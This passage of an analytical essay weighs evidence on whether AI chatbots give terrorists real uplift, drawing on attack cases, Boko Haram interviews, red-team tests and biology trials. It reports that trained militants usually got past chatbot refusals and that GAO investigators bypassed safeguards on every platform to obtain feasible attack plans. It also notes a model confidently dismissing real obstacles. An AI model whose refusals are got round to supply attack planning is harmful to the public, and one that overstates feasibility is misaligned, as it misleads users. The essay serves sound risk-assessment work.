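### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, parked a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself inside the truck just before it blew up. The explosion injured seven people, none seriously. Police said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in his preparations. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

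The Livelsberger case is poor evidence that chatbots enable new actors. He had years of military training and would have been dangerous without a chatbot. If OpenAI's description is right, a web search would have answered the same questions a little more slowly. The explosion did little damage to the hotel, so whatever help the chatbot gave did not produce a competent bombing.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 comes closer. The bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, died in the explosion, which injured four other people. He was not a soldier and had no known ties to an organisation. In court papers, the FBI said that records from an AI chat application showed a user it believed to be Bartkus researching explosions. But prosecutors also charged a second man with supplying large quantities of material for the bomb, so even here the attacker seems to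 have relied on another person for materials, which CSIS says AI can't provide. The bomb might not have worked without the chatbot's help, or Bartkus might have learned the same things from the internet, as earlier bombers did. Nothing made public so far shows which is true.

The deadliest of the three attacks was a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi, India, on 10 November 2025, which killed more than a dozen people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. Indian police said the cell included several doctors and that they had seized nearly three tonnes of bomb-making material from it shortly before the attack.

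The cell therefore had educated members, money, a store of material and people who trusted each other, but it may have lacked someone trained to make bombs. If ChatGPT filled that gap, Delhi would be the best example so far of AI standing in for a specialist, as Fishman expects it to. But the fact that the cell did research with a chatbot doesn't establish that the research shaped the bomb. The doctors also show that people with professional training do sometimes join such groups, although Amodei thinks they have too much to lose.

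In all three cases, the chatbot was one of several sources of help, and neither the method nor the scale of the attack was new. Nobody has shown that any of the attacks would have failed or not happened without the chatbot, and three cases with no comparison group couldn't show it.

### What former members of Boko Haram described

France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that analysts had mostly inferred terrorists' use of AI from traces in forums and Telegram groups, and had concluded that groups used it largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. This method is biased towards propaganda, because groups publish it, and misses uses they don't publish, such as asking a chatbot about a broken weapon.

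Antonia Juelich's study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which Cambridge University published in July 2026, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. Juelich had already worked on the group for nearly a decade. The interviewees came from both of its main factions, which are rivals. One faction, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to the Islamic State's global network.

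They said the practice began with outside teachers. According to HSToday, foreign operatives visited ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes one such workshop, where dozens of members sat around a big screen and a commander saw OpenAI's logo for the first time. The rival faction got its training through different jihadist contacts. Both factions adopted the tools, which makes it less likely that the whole story rests on one enthusiastic commander.

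The specialist units that grew out of this training put questions to chatbots for other fighters. Low-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves, so they sent their questions to a commander or to the unit, which asked the chatbot and passed on the answer. The units also managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Interviewees named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

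Members asked the chatbots about almost everything an armed group does, including how to identify and maintain captured weapons, improve explosives, plan a raid, keep communications secret, and work out what had gone wrong after a failure. "It is like a human robot! We used it a lot," one member says in the extract printed in ADF Magazine. The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained users said they could usually get past the refusals.

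Former members said their bombs had become more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. One fighter said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

This is a gain if it happened as described, but it is hard to say how much of it came from AI. A party of 20 can't lose 60 people, so sending fewer fighters would have saved lives even if the group had learned nothing about tactics from the chatbot. We would also need to know whether the smaller parties achieved as much. And the advice is in any handbook of guerrilla warfare, which Boko Haram had plenty of time to find in well over a decade of fighting.

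But such a handbook is the wrong baseline if nobody in the group had opened one or was going to. A commander in the bush who can ask a chatbot about his last battle in his own words and get an answer might otherwise have had only his own judgement. Old information can then produce a new result, though this is still only a change in degree.

Some of the advice was bad. In one case, ISWAP wanted to get riders over the trenches that protected army bases, and used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," another former fighter told Juelich, in an interview the Washington Examiner quotes. But the motorcycle training was itself trial and error, based on a chatbot's advice.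 It illustrates both a false affordance and the need for tacit knowledge, since jumping a motorcycle takes practice that reading can't replace. Still, a commander willing to lose 18 people may have considered the training a success because it produced eight riders who could make the jump.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

Juelich's study relies entirely on what former fighters remember and are willing to say. They may exaggerate what impressed them, or credit the chatbot with improvements that came from practice, better materials or a new commander. An interviewer can't measure how powerful last year's bombs were. The interviewees often compared the group before and after it had AI, but comparisons from memory can't replace a comparison with a similar group that didn't have AI.

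Juelich does not measure the gain or claim that any attack depended on AI, though one passage of the study seems to go further. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* quotes the study as saying that parallel improvements "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", and that no single enhancement would have made these operations possible.

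The two statements are compatible, however. The passage compares many improvements with one, so it describes the same multiplication of small gains discussed earlier. It doesn't compare groups with and without AI. A group could get the same improvements from foreign instructors, captured equipment and money, and ISWAP had some of all three. So the study offers no firm evidence of new acts.

Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University who has also studied how jihadist groups use AI, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. His findings make it less likely that the interviewees invented the whole thing, but they don't show how large the gains are.

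The dates matter too, because chatbots were much weaker in 2023 than in 2026. News reports disagree about when Juelich did the interviews. Small Wars Journal puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, France 24 puts the latest in the middle of 2025, and the Washington Examiner says 2025 and 2026. Sources agree more about when the group was using AI. Chow reports use throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025, and ASIS International says the use was mainly from 2024. AI companies told the New York Times that their safety measures have improved a good deal since then, but the study doesn't test whether the group's methods would still work. It also doesn't show what the same units could do with today's models, which would be more useful to them for any request the models answered.

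The recent rise in ISWAP's attacks, from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025 according to Vision of Humanity, is weak evidence that AI made the group more effective. The training in AI began in 2023, and ISWAP had already had some of it before 2024, when it carried out only 20 attacks. The rise fits better with the arrival of the 13 instructors mentioned earlier, whom the Islamic State sent in late 2024 to teach the group to use drones. Weather, army deployments and fighting between the factions could also have contributed, and nobody has tried to separate these causes.

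Boko Haram was already extremely violent before it had chatbots. ASIS International puts the deaths in the conflict at about 43,000 since the group emerged in the early 2000s. Nothing in the interviews suggests that AI has increased the worst harm the group could do in one attack. Some interviewees said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich treats this as a warning while stating that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". This evidence about intent slightly weakens CSIS's argument that groups with political aims have little interest in such weapons, but it does not show whether a chatbot could help Boko Haram get one.

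### Asking chatbots for attack plans

Tests can only show what a chatbot will provide to someone who wants to do harm. GAO ran its covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced plans for bombings designed to kill large numbers of people, and two produced plans for infrastructure attacks designed to cause economic damage. Each plan took less than 12 hours and included specific targets, locations, timing and methods. At some point, each platform refused, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO's investigators overcame these safeguards every time.

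GAO checked the plans it got from chatbots more thoroughly than most testers have. Its investigators verified them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible, so the plans weren't just plausible-sounding nonsense. But the test stopped at planning, so it doesn't rule out CSIS's objections about composure, materials and practical skill.

If an ordinary person could get the same plans in a day, more new actors would get as far as having a plan. But GAO reports no second team that planned the same attacks with a library and a search engine, so the comparison with weeks or months of work is an untested judgement. And with only one plan from each of the four platforms, we know that success was possible on all of them but not how often a less practised user would succeed.

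"Failed defences" refers here to older defences, such as informants and tips from families, so it doesn't include a chatbot's failure to refuse. Refusals are a new protection that limits a new source of help. When they fail, attackers can get that help, but the older defences are no weaker than they were.

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, launched at the United Nations in the summer of 2026, covers many more models and questions in much less depth. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), the testers gave 27 leading models almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist activity. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable uplift. The German broadcaster DW reports the share as 32 percent of more than 2,300 requests.

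In October, Tech Against Terrorism shared further results, and the headlines became more alarming. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed the group's terrorism safety test, and McElroy's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that models had given seriously dangerous responses to the questions. The October figure is nearly double July's, but this doesn't show that the problem grew, because the July figure is a share of responses and the October figure is a share of models. A model could fail the test by giving dangerous help on a small fraction of the prompts, so both figures could be true of the same set of answers.

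| Figure | What it is a share of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 32% gave usable help (July) | Responses | DW |
| 57% refused (July) | Responses | ASIS International |
| Three in five failed (October) | Models | CBS News |

Even specialists confuse the share of models with the share of responses. ICCT says the benchmark found that a third of the models gave helpful answers, but the figure refers to a third of responses. The difference matters because governments could concentrate on nine companies or fewer if a third of the models always helped and the rest never did, but would have to deal with all the companies if every model helped a third of the time.

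The truth is somewhere between the two, and probably nearer the first. Open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. If five of the 27 models were of this kind and each gave usable help 95 percent of the time, the other 22 would need to average only about 18 percent to produce the overall figure of 32 percent. But an attacker who can choose a model will get roughly the success rate of the most compliant one they know of and can run, not the average.

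The refusals and the usable answers make up 89 percent of the responses. In the rest, the model presumably answered but said nothing of value.

"Uplift" in these results means that graders thought an answer would help. Nobody compared people who had the answers with people who didn't, so the benchmark measures what chatbots offer but not what anyone could do with it. Like GAO's tests, it is relevant to new actors. Its single questions probably understate what a determined user would get, since GAO's investigators got a full plan from every platform they tried after only hours of persistence. But the testers knew what to ask because they took their prompts from real cases, and a beginner might never think of the right question.

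### Efficiency or early adoption

Glazzard and colleagues can read these cases as support for their view. The attackers used familiar weapons, and the deadliest had an organisation with other sources of skill. Where a chatbot proposed something unusual, as with the motorcycles, it went badly. CSIS repeats a complaint that claims about AI and terrorism reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". The uses demonstrated since then are mostly troubleshooting, research and planning.

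Europe's security services seem to agree so far. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found a threat that was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed", with national threat levels much the same as the year before. Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they describe a period when few of the known plots had happened. The services were also assessing terrorism in general, not the effect of AI. Still, if chatbots had already made attackers much more capable, these services would be the most likely to notice.

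In the podcast episode *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt*, Juelich and Field (2026) say that Boko Haram and other groups adopted the most advanced AI faster than most governments did. Juelich emphasises that Boko Haram, an insurgent army in one of the least connected parts of the world, had trainers, subscriptions and a help desk for chatbots within about two years of ChatGPT's release, while outside experts still thought jihadists were slow adopters who mainly made propaganda.

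Juelich has the stronger argument on that point. Glazzard and colleagues published their article before the study appeared, and it was fair at the time to judge that there was limited evidence of better operational capability. But the evidence was limited partly because researchers had been looking at forums and social media. Low internet use in a country is also a weak barrier, because a small unit with laptops can ask questions for hundreds of fighters who have never been online.

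Fast adoption isn't evidence of a large effect, though, and these readings conflict less than they seem to. A group can adopt a tool early, build a staff around it, and still get only a moderate improvement in what it already did, which is roughly what the former members describe. Even a moderate improvement would matter, because Boko Haram kills a great many people with conventional weapons. A group that already has trained operators could also use a better model on the day it came out.

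The cases so far give little support to either reading on whether chatbots enable new actors, which is the most open question about conventional violence. Boko Haram's units served experienced fighters, and GAO's investigators were professionals. Young, untrained people who act alone are the ones to watch. About a third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18, according to Cook, and officials there are increasingly worried about teenagers who want violence for its own sake and spend much of their lives online. If chatbots are making untrained people capable of complicated attacks, these teenagers should be among the first to show it. In the Finnish case Cook describes from that year, a 16-year-old stabbed three fellow pupils, which took no technical skill.

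## Whether missing knowledge is what stops biological attacks

Producing a dangerous virus takes skills that few people have. If AI gave those skills to untrained people, it would both enable new attackers and make larger attacks possible, so biology is the clearest test of whether AI changes terrorism in kind.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that biology has no equivalent of the scarce material needed for a nuclear bomb, because living things copy themselves and much of the equipment is common. They count skill among the main barriers that stop a novice. Whether AI can remove that barrier depends on what the skill consists of.

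### Money and scientists were not enough

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A recipe can tell a beginner to knead dough until it is elastic, but it may take a few failed loaves to learn what that feels like. Biologists also learn much of their work through practice, alongside someone who has done it before.

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that failed for lack of knowledge. The cult spent years trying to make biological weapons before its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. It had tens of thousands of followers, its own laboratories, members with scientific degrees and, by some estimates, about a billion dollars. It released biological agents several times in the early 1990s, apparently without killing anyone. In 1993, members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a harmless strain.

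This is ambiguous evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument. Historians still disagree about why Aum used that strain. If its scientists didn't realise that it was harmless, they lacked a fact that an expert could have told them in one sentence. Aum also had an impatient leader and valued loyalty highly in the people it trusted with secret work. Better advice might have corrected the mistake about the strain, but it wouldn't have changed how the cult was run.

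In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argued that governments had run into similar trouble. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, and they still found it hard to reproduce each other's work. When the authorities moved production of one weapon to a new plant, they had to send experienced staff as well as written instructions, and the plant still took years to succeed. She argued that know-how belongs to teams as much as to individuals, so secrecy and bad management can keep a programme from using the knowledge its members have.

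The Soviet record is good evidence that documents alone aren't enough to make a weapon. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a chatbot, unlike a document, can answer questions. The Soviet military also wanted large stocks that would survive storage and delivery by missile, so someone trying to start an epidemic might not face all the same difficulties.

### The case for know-how that fits into words

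In a RAND paper published on December 31, 2025, Brent and McKelvey in effect argue that much of what analysts call tacit knowledge just hasn't been written down. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no training in chemistry and nobody to teach him, but who carried out a series of complex chemical procedures to make an explosive. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011.

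Brent and McKelvey combined this case with past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. From these they listed what makes a technical project succeed, all of which a language model can describe. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus from manufactured DNA and found the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, and that safety assessments that rely on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

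The Oslo bomber showed that one determined person can learn a dangerous craft alone. But we don't know how many others tried something similar and gave up, so we can't infer much from his case about how common such people are. He also had months of free time and enough money to rent a farm. And living cells are harder to work with than most chemicals in one respect, since they can die for reasons a beginner can't see.

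The conversations with the three models have a different limitation, which is that they tested only whether the guidance was right. Finding out whether a beginner could follow it requires putting beginners in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American research non-profit, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

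The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions. They had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the machines. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

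Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. These are the results, with the figures for single tasks as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* rounds them:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
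| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial did not detect that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence. Its clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but the trial compared several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one such result could easily be luck.

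The cell culture result is also a problem for the tacit-knowledge argument. Keeping cells alive requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether they look healthy, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded. Assembling DNA depends much more on choosing the right sequences and materials, which is knowledge that people can write down. Yet it was much harder in this trial, and fewer than one in five participants in either group succeeded.

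Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks without AI, a teacher or much experience. This doesn't show they could have made a dangerous virus, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the tasks were separate exercises, and Active Site considers the virus it used simpler to build than influenza. But if a few undergraduates can get this far in 156 hours, missing knowledge can't be all that has prevented biological attacks.

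### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence, four in the AI group and five in the internet group, which worked without AI. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish, about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group.

With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If each person in the AI group had a 10 percent chance of finishing, we would expect seven or eight of the 77 to finish, but four or fewer would do so about one time in ten. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about 36 percent of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, it would have found one 73 percent of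 the time.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model to get more out of the data. The best estimate is that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, though the estimated probability that it helped is about 85 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight than a planned one.

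The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed, the difference would almost certainly have shown up in the individual tasks. A gain of 1.4 times is a change in degree for any one task, but gains of that size can compound over a long sequence of tasks, and the trial was too small to show whether they did.

There are other signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps aren't independent: someone who fails an early one can't reach the next. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

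Assembling DNA may also explain why the AI group did no better overall. The percentages imply that about 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, which was the hands-on final task, and about 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet group, about nine produced the virus, about 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. Most of the AI users who produced the virus fell short because they didn't assemble the DNA, a task on which the models often gave wrong information. A model that made fewer of these mistakes might have led to a noticeably different result, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

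An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found a difference in the same direction but was much too small to be conclusive. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The study's staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups.

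Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the pilot's task was too easy to reveal uplift, because people without AI could mostly complete it with a little help. The larger Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because its sequence of tasks was so hard that hardly anyone completed it.

### Novices at a computer

Studies without a laboratory are much easier to run, and the early ones found little evidence that AI helped. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2024 RAND study in which 45 people planned hypothetical biological attacks. Those with AI did not write significantly better plans than those with only the internet. The models in that study are long out of date, so its results no longer show what AI can do.

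Research with 2025 models produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models, while others had only the internet.

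Average accuracy was about 5 percent for novices without AI and just over 17 percent for those with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, a figure that makes the gain sound slightly larger. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28 percent, novices without it 5 percent, and expert virologists 22 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate what they know.

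AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem. Everyone who attempted it had received the scientific paper it was based on, and people without AI scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues think AI made no clear difference because participants no longer had to find the right source. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding information, as GAO's investigators also found when they planned conventional attacks.

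The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, a model alone scored 49 percent and novices using AI scored 25 percent. Many novices tried to check the answers but didn't know enough to do it well, and presumably sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Even with AI, the novices got about five out of six answers wrong. They were also overconfident, and were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were completely certain. These errors may matter more in a laboratory than on an exam that rewards each correct answer, because one mistake can make a procedure fail.

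### Why good answers did not become working experiments

The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models can't be why AI helped so much in one and so little in the other. The obvious difference is that participants in the laboratory needed manual skill to measure tiny volumes accurately and keep their samples clean, while answering a question about an experiment takes none. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a movement looks like.

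The text-only models also couldn't see what was in front of the user. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. A later version, used in the final pilot, seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

Novices also asked poor questions. They may not know which details are relevant, or that they should send a photograph of their cells. Two in five people in the AI group at Active Site never uploaded an image. A member of the trial team explains in a METR post (2026) that such a trial measures both the model's ability and the user's ability to draw on it, so it may understate what a more practised user could achieve. Poor questions can't be the whole explanation, because people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture,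 though they didn't necessarily use the models more skilfully.

When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. An expert might have spotted these mistakes immediately, but a novice would find out only when the experiment failed, if at all. Participants with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

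Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI lowered their estimate of how much it had helped them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Part of the gap also arises because the studies counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted every correct answer to many questions, so even moderate improvements were easy to detect. Active Site's main result depended on whether each person passed three hard tasks. The two studies disagree less if we look at the smaller steps instead, because AI usually helped with those in the laboratory too, though by a much smaller amount.

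A real attacker's situation would differ from the trial in ways that could make AI more or less useful. The trial provided a working laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up and buy materials without attracting attention. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, get advice from other people, and learn to use the models well. Nobody knows which differences matter more, so we shouldn't treat 1.4 as an estimate of how much AI helps terrorists.

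### Newer models on paper

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial. AI companies describe their tests of new models in documents called system cards, and Anthropic's cards for 2026 include several trials with human participants.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to write complete instructions for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. People using the model made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete set of instructions, and the best attempt still had two of the errors, so anyone who followed it would fail unless they noticed and corrected them.

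Progress from one model to the next was also uneven. People using Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 errors. They had four days instead of three, so the newer model may not have been worse. The model working alone averaged 4.0 errors, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people often added little.

Anthropic ran a different kind of exercise for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams those were.

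This is the best evidence so far that AI can substitute for missing expertise. But it concerns only planning, and everyone on the biology side already had a doctorate. It shows that a general biologist can come close to matching a specialist at planning, which is far from showing that an untrained person can match a biologist at lab work. When Anthropic had five teams plan a catastrophic biological attack with Mythos 5, reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The teams reported the least help with acquiring and producing the agent, the stages that depend most on physical work.

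The card for Mythos 5.1 also suggests that one cause of the gap remains. According to Anthropic, the model often produced optimistic plans and told users that real obstacles weren't a problem, then revised the plan when somebody objected. Some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. This handicaps novices much more than experts, and a more knowledgeable model won't solve the problem if it sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

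Less is known about human trials of OpenAI's models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four tests of biological knowledge, the model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and Notebookcheck reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra has the same rating. These ratings and test scores don't measure what a beginner could do with the models in a laboratory.

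### Whether the gap is closing

People using AI are catching up with specialists on computer-based tasks, and the models themselves have outperformed most experts on several tests. It is unknown whether novices are also doing better in the laboratory. The biology tests that Anthropic lists for these three models were all done on paper or on a computer. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, but no repeat with newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

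AI's help to novices should improve somewhat. Models that analyse genetic sequences more accurately should help more with the task on which the AI group fell behind, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools released since the trial already make fewer such errors. People are also becoming more used to working with AI. But novices still need time to practise handling cells, and they may be less likely to question a wrong answer from a model that is usually right.

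Forecasts are only a limited guide to how much AI helps. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before it was known. The typical forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with typical forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent, but they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

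After learning the result, the forecasters expected about 7 percent of an AI group to finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent in 2030. These estimates are cautious, and the forecasters may have overreacted to having been wrong. Parry and colleagues point out that AI models have tended to improve on tests of knowledge faster than forecasters expected.

The same forecasters also estimated how much laboratory skill matters to the overall danger. They estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Their typical estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the trial's result. It was 0.7 percent when they were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI finished, compared with 5 percent of those without.

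So the forecasters thought that making novices five times as successful would roughly double the risk. One reason the risk would rise less than fivefold is that their definition included laboratory accidents, which could happen whatever novices knew. Another is presumably that an attacker needs more than skill. If they are right, missing knowledge is one important barrier among several, and removing it would make an attack more likely but not easy. But before the forecasters saw the result and one another's answers, their estimates varied widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more.

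The trials so far also leave out the people whom AI might help most. Active Site excluded anyone with more than a few weeks of relevant laboratory experience, while Anthropic's trial used biologists but involved no laboratory work. Someone who dropped out of a doctorate after two years in a laboratory already has much of the manual skill that the novices lacked, and would find it easier to recognise bad advice. METR wants researchers to start developing trials of more experienced people now, although such people are harder to recruit and the work needs closer oversight. If AI does enable more people to carry out biological attacks, the first of them will probably have some training.

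## Whether detection and defence keep pace

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether AI makes attackers more skilled, but the number of attacks also depends on how many plots are stopped. If AI made plotters much harder to find, the usual defences could fail even if attackers became no more skilled.

In its study of bomb plots, GovAI considers whether AI could give plotters better technical help than they could otherwise get, and whether it could make them harder to detect. Its preliminary review of past cases found precedents for both, and found that the police foil a large fraction of bomb plots. GovAI concludes that assessments of AI risk should cover help with avoiding detection as well as technical knowledge.

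### How plots come to light

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, almost half of them involving explosives. Police, informants or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of the plots, and only 25 had any success.

Surveillance was the main reason that 36 percent of the foiled plots failed, and informants were the main reason for 29 percent. Tips from the community or the plotter's family accounted for 17 percent, and people who intervened on the spot for 13 percent. START could tell when 114 of the plots were discovered. The authorities discovered 61 of these while the plotters were still telling people what they wanted to do, and only 13 while the plotters were acquiring weapons or skills.

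The 82 percent figure probably overstates how many real attacks the police prevented. In 12 of the 61 plots discovered early, the police let the plotters go on until the last moment, usually because undercover officers had supplied fake weapons. Some of those plotters might never have found real weapons.

Some plotters are caught through their purchases. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes a French far-right extremist who offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles, grenade launchers and 125 kilograms of TNT. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested the buyer at the Polish border in 2016. Others make mistakes. In 2005, a group robbing petrol stations near Los Angeles to pay for attacks dropped a mobile phone at one station, which led the police to the plot.

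Tips from relatives and acquaintances matter more when the security services wouldn't be watching the attacker. Irving describes a RAND study of 640 plots to attack people in public places, whatever the motive. More than half ended before anyone was hurt, and two-thirds of those ended because of a tip from the public. In one case, a grandmother found her grandson's written plans for an attack on the anniversary of the Columbine school shooting and called for help.

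In START's data, other people at least partly foiled about 99 plots, while 16 ended because the plotters made a technical mistake or changed their minds. This suggests that AI could do more harm by hiding plotters than by teaching them. However, the police stopped many plots before the plotters had a chance to fail, so we don't know how many of those plotters were competent enough to succeed.

### Asking a machine instead of a person

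Unlike a bomb-making manual, a human mentor can answer questions, but the mentor may be an informant. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI combines the flexibility of a mentor with the secrecy of working alone.

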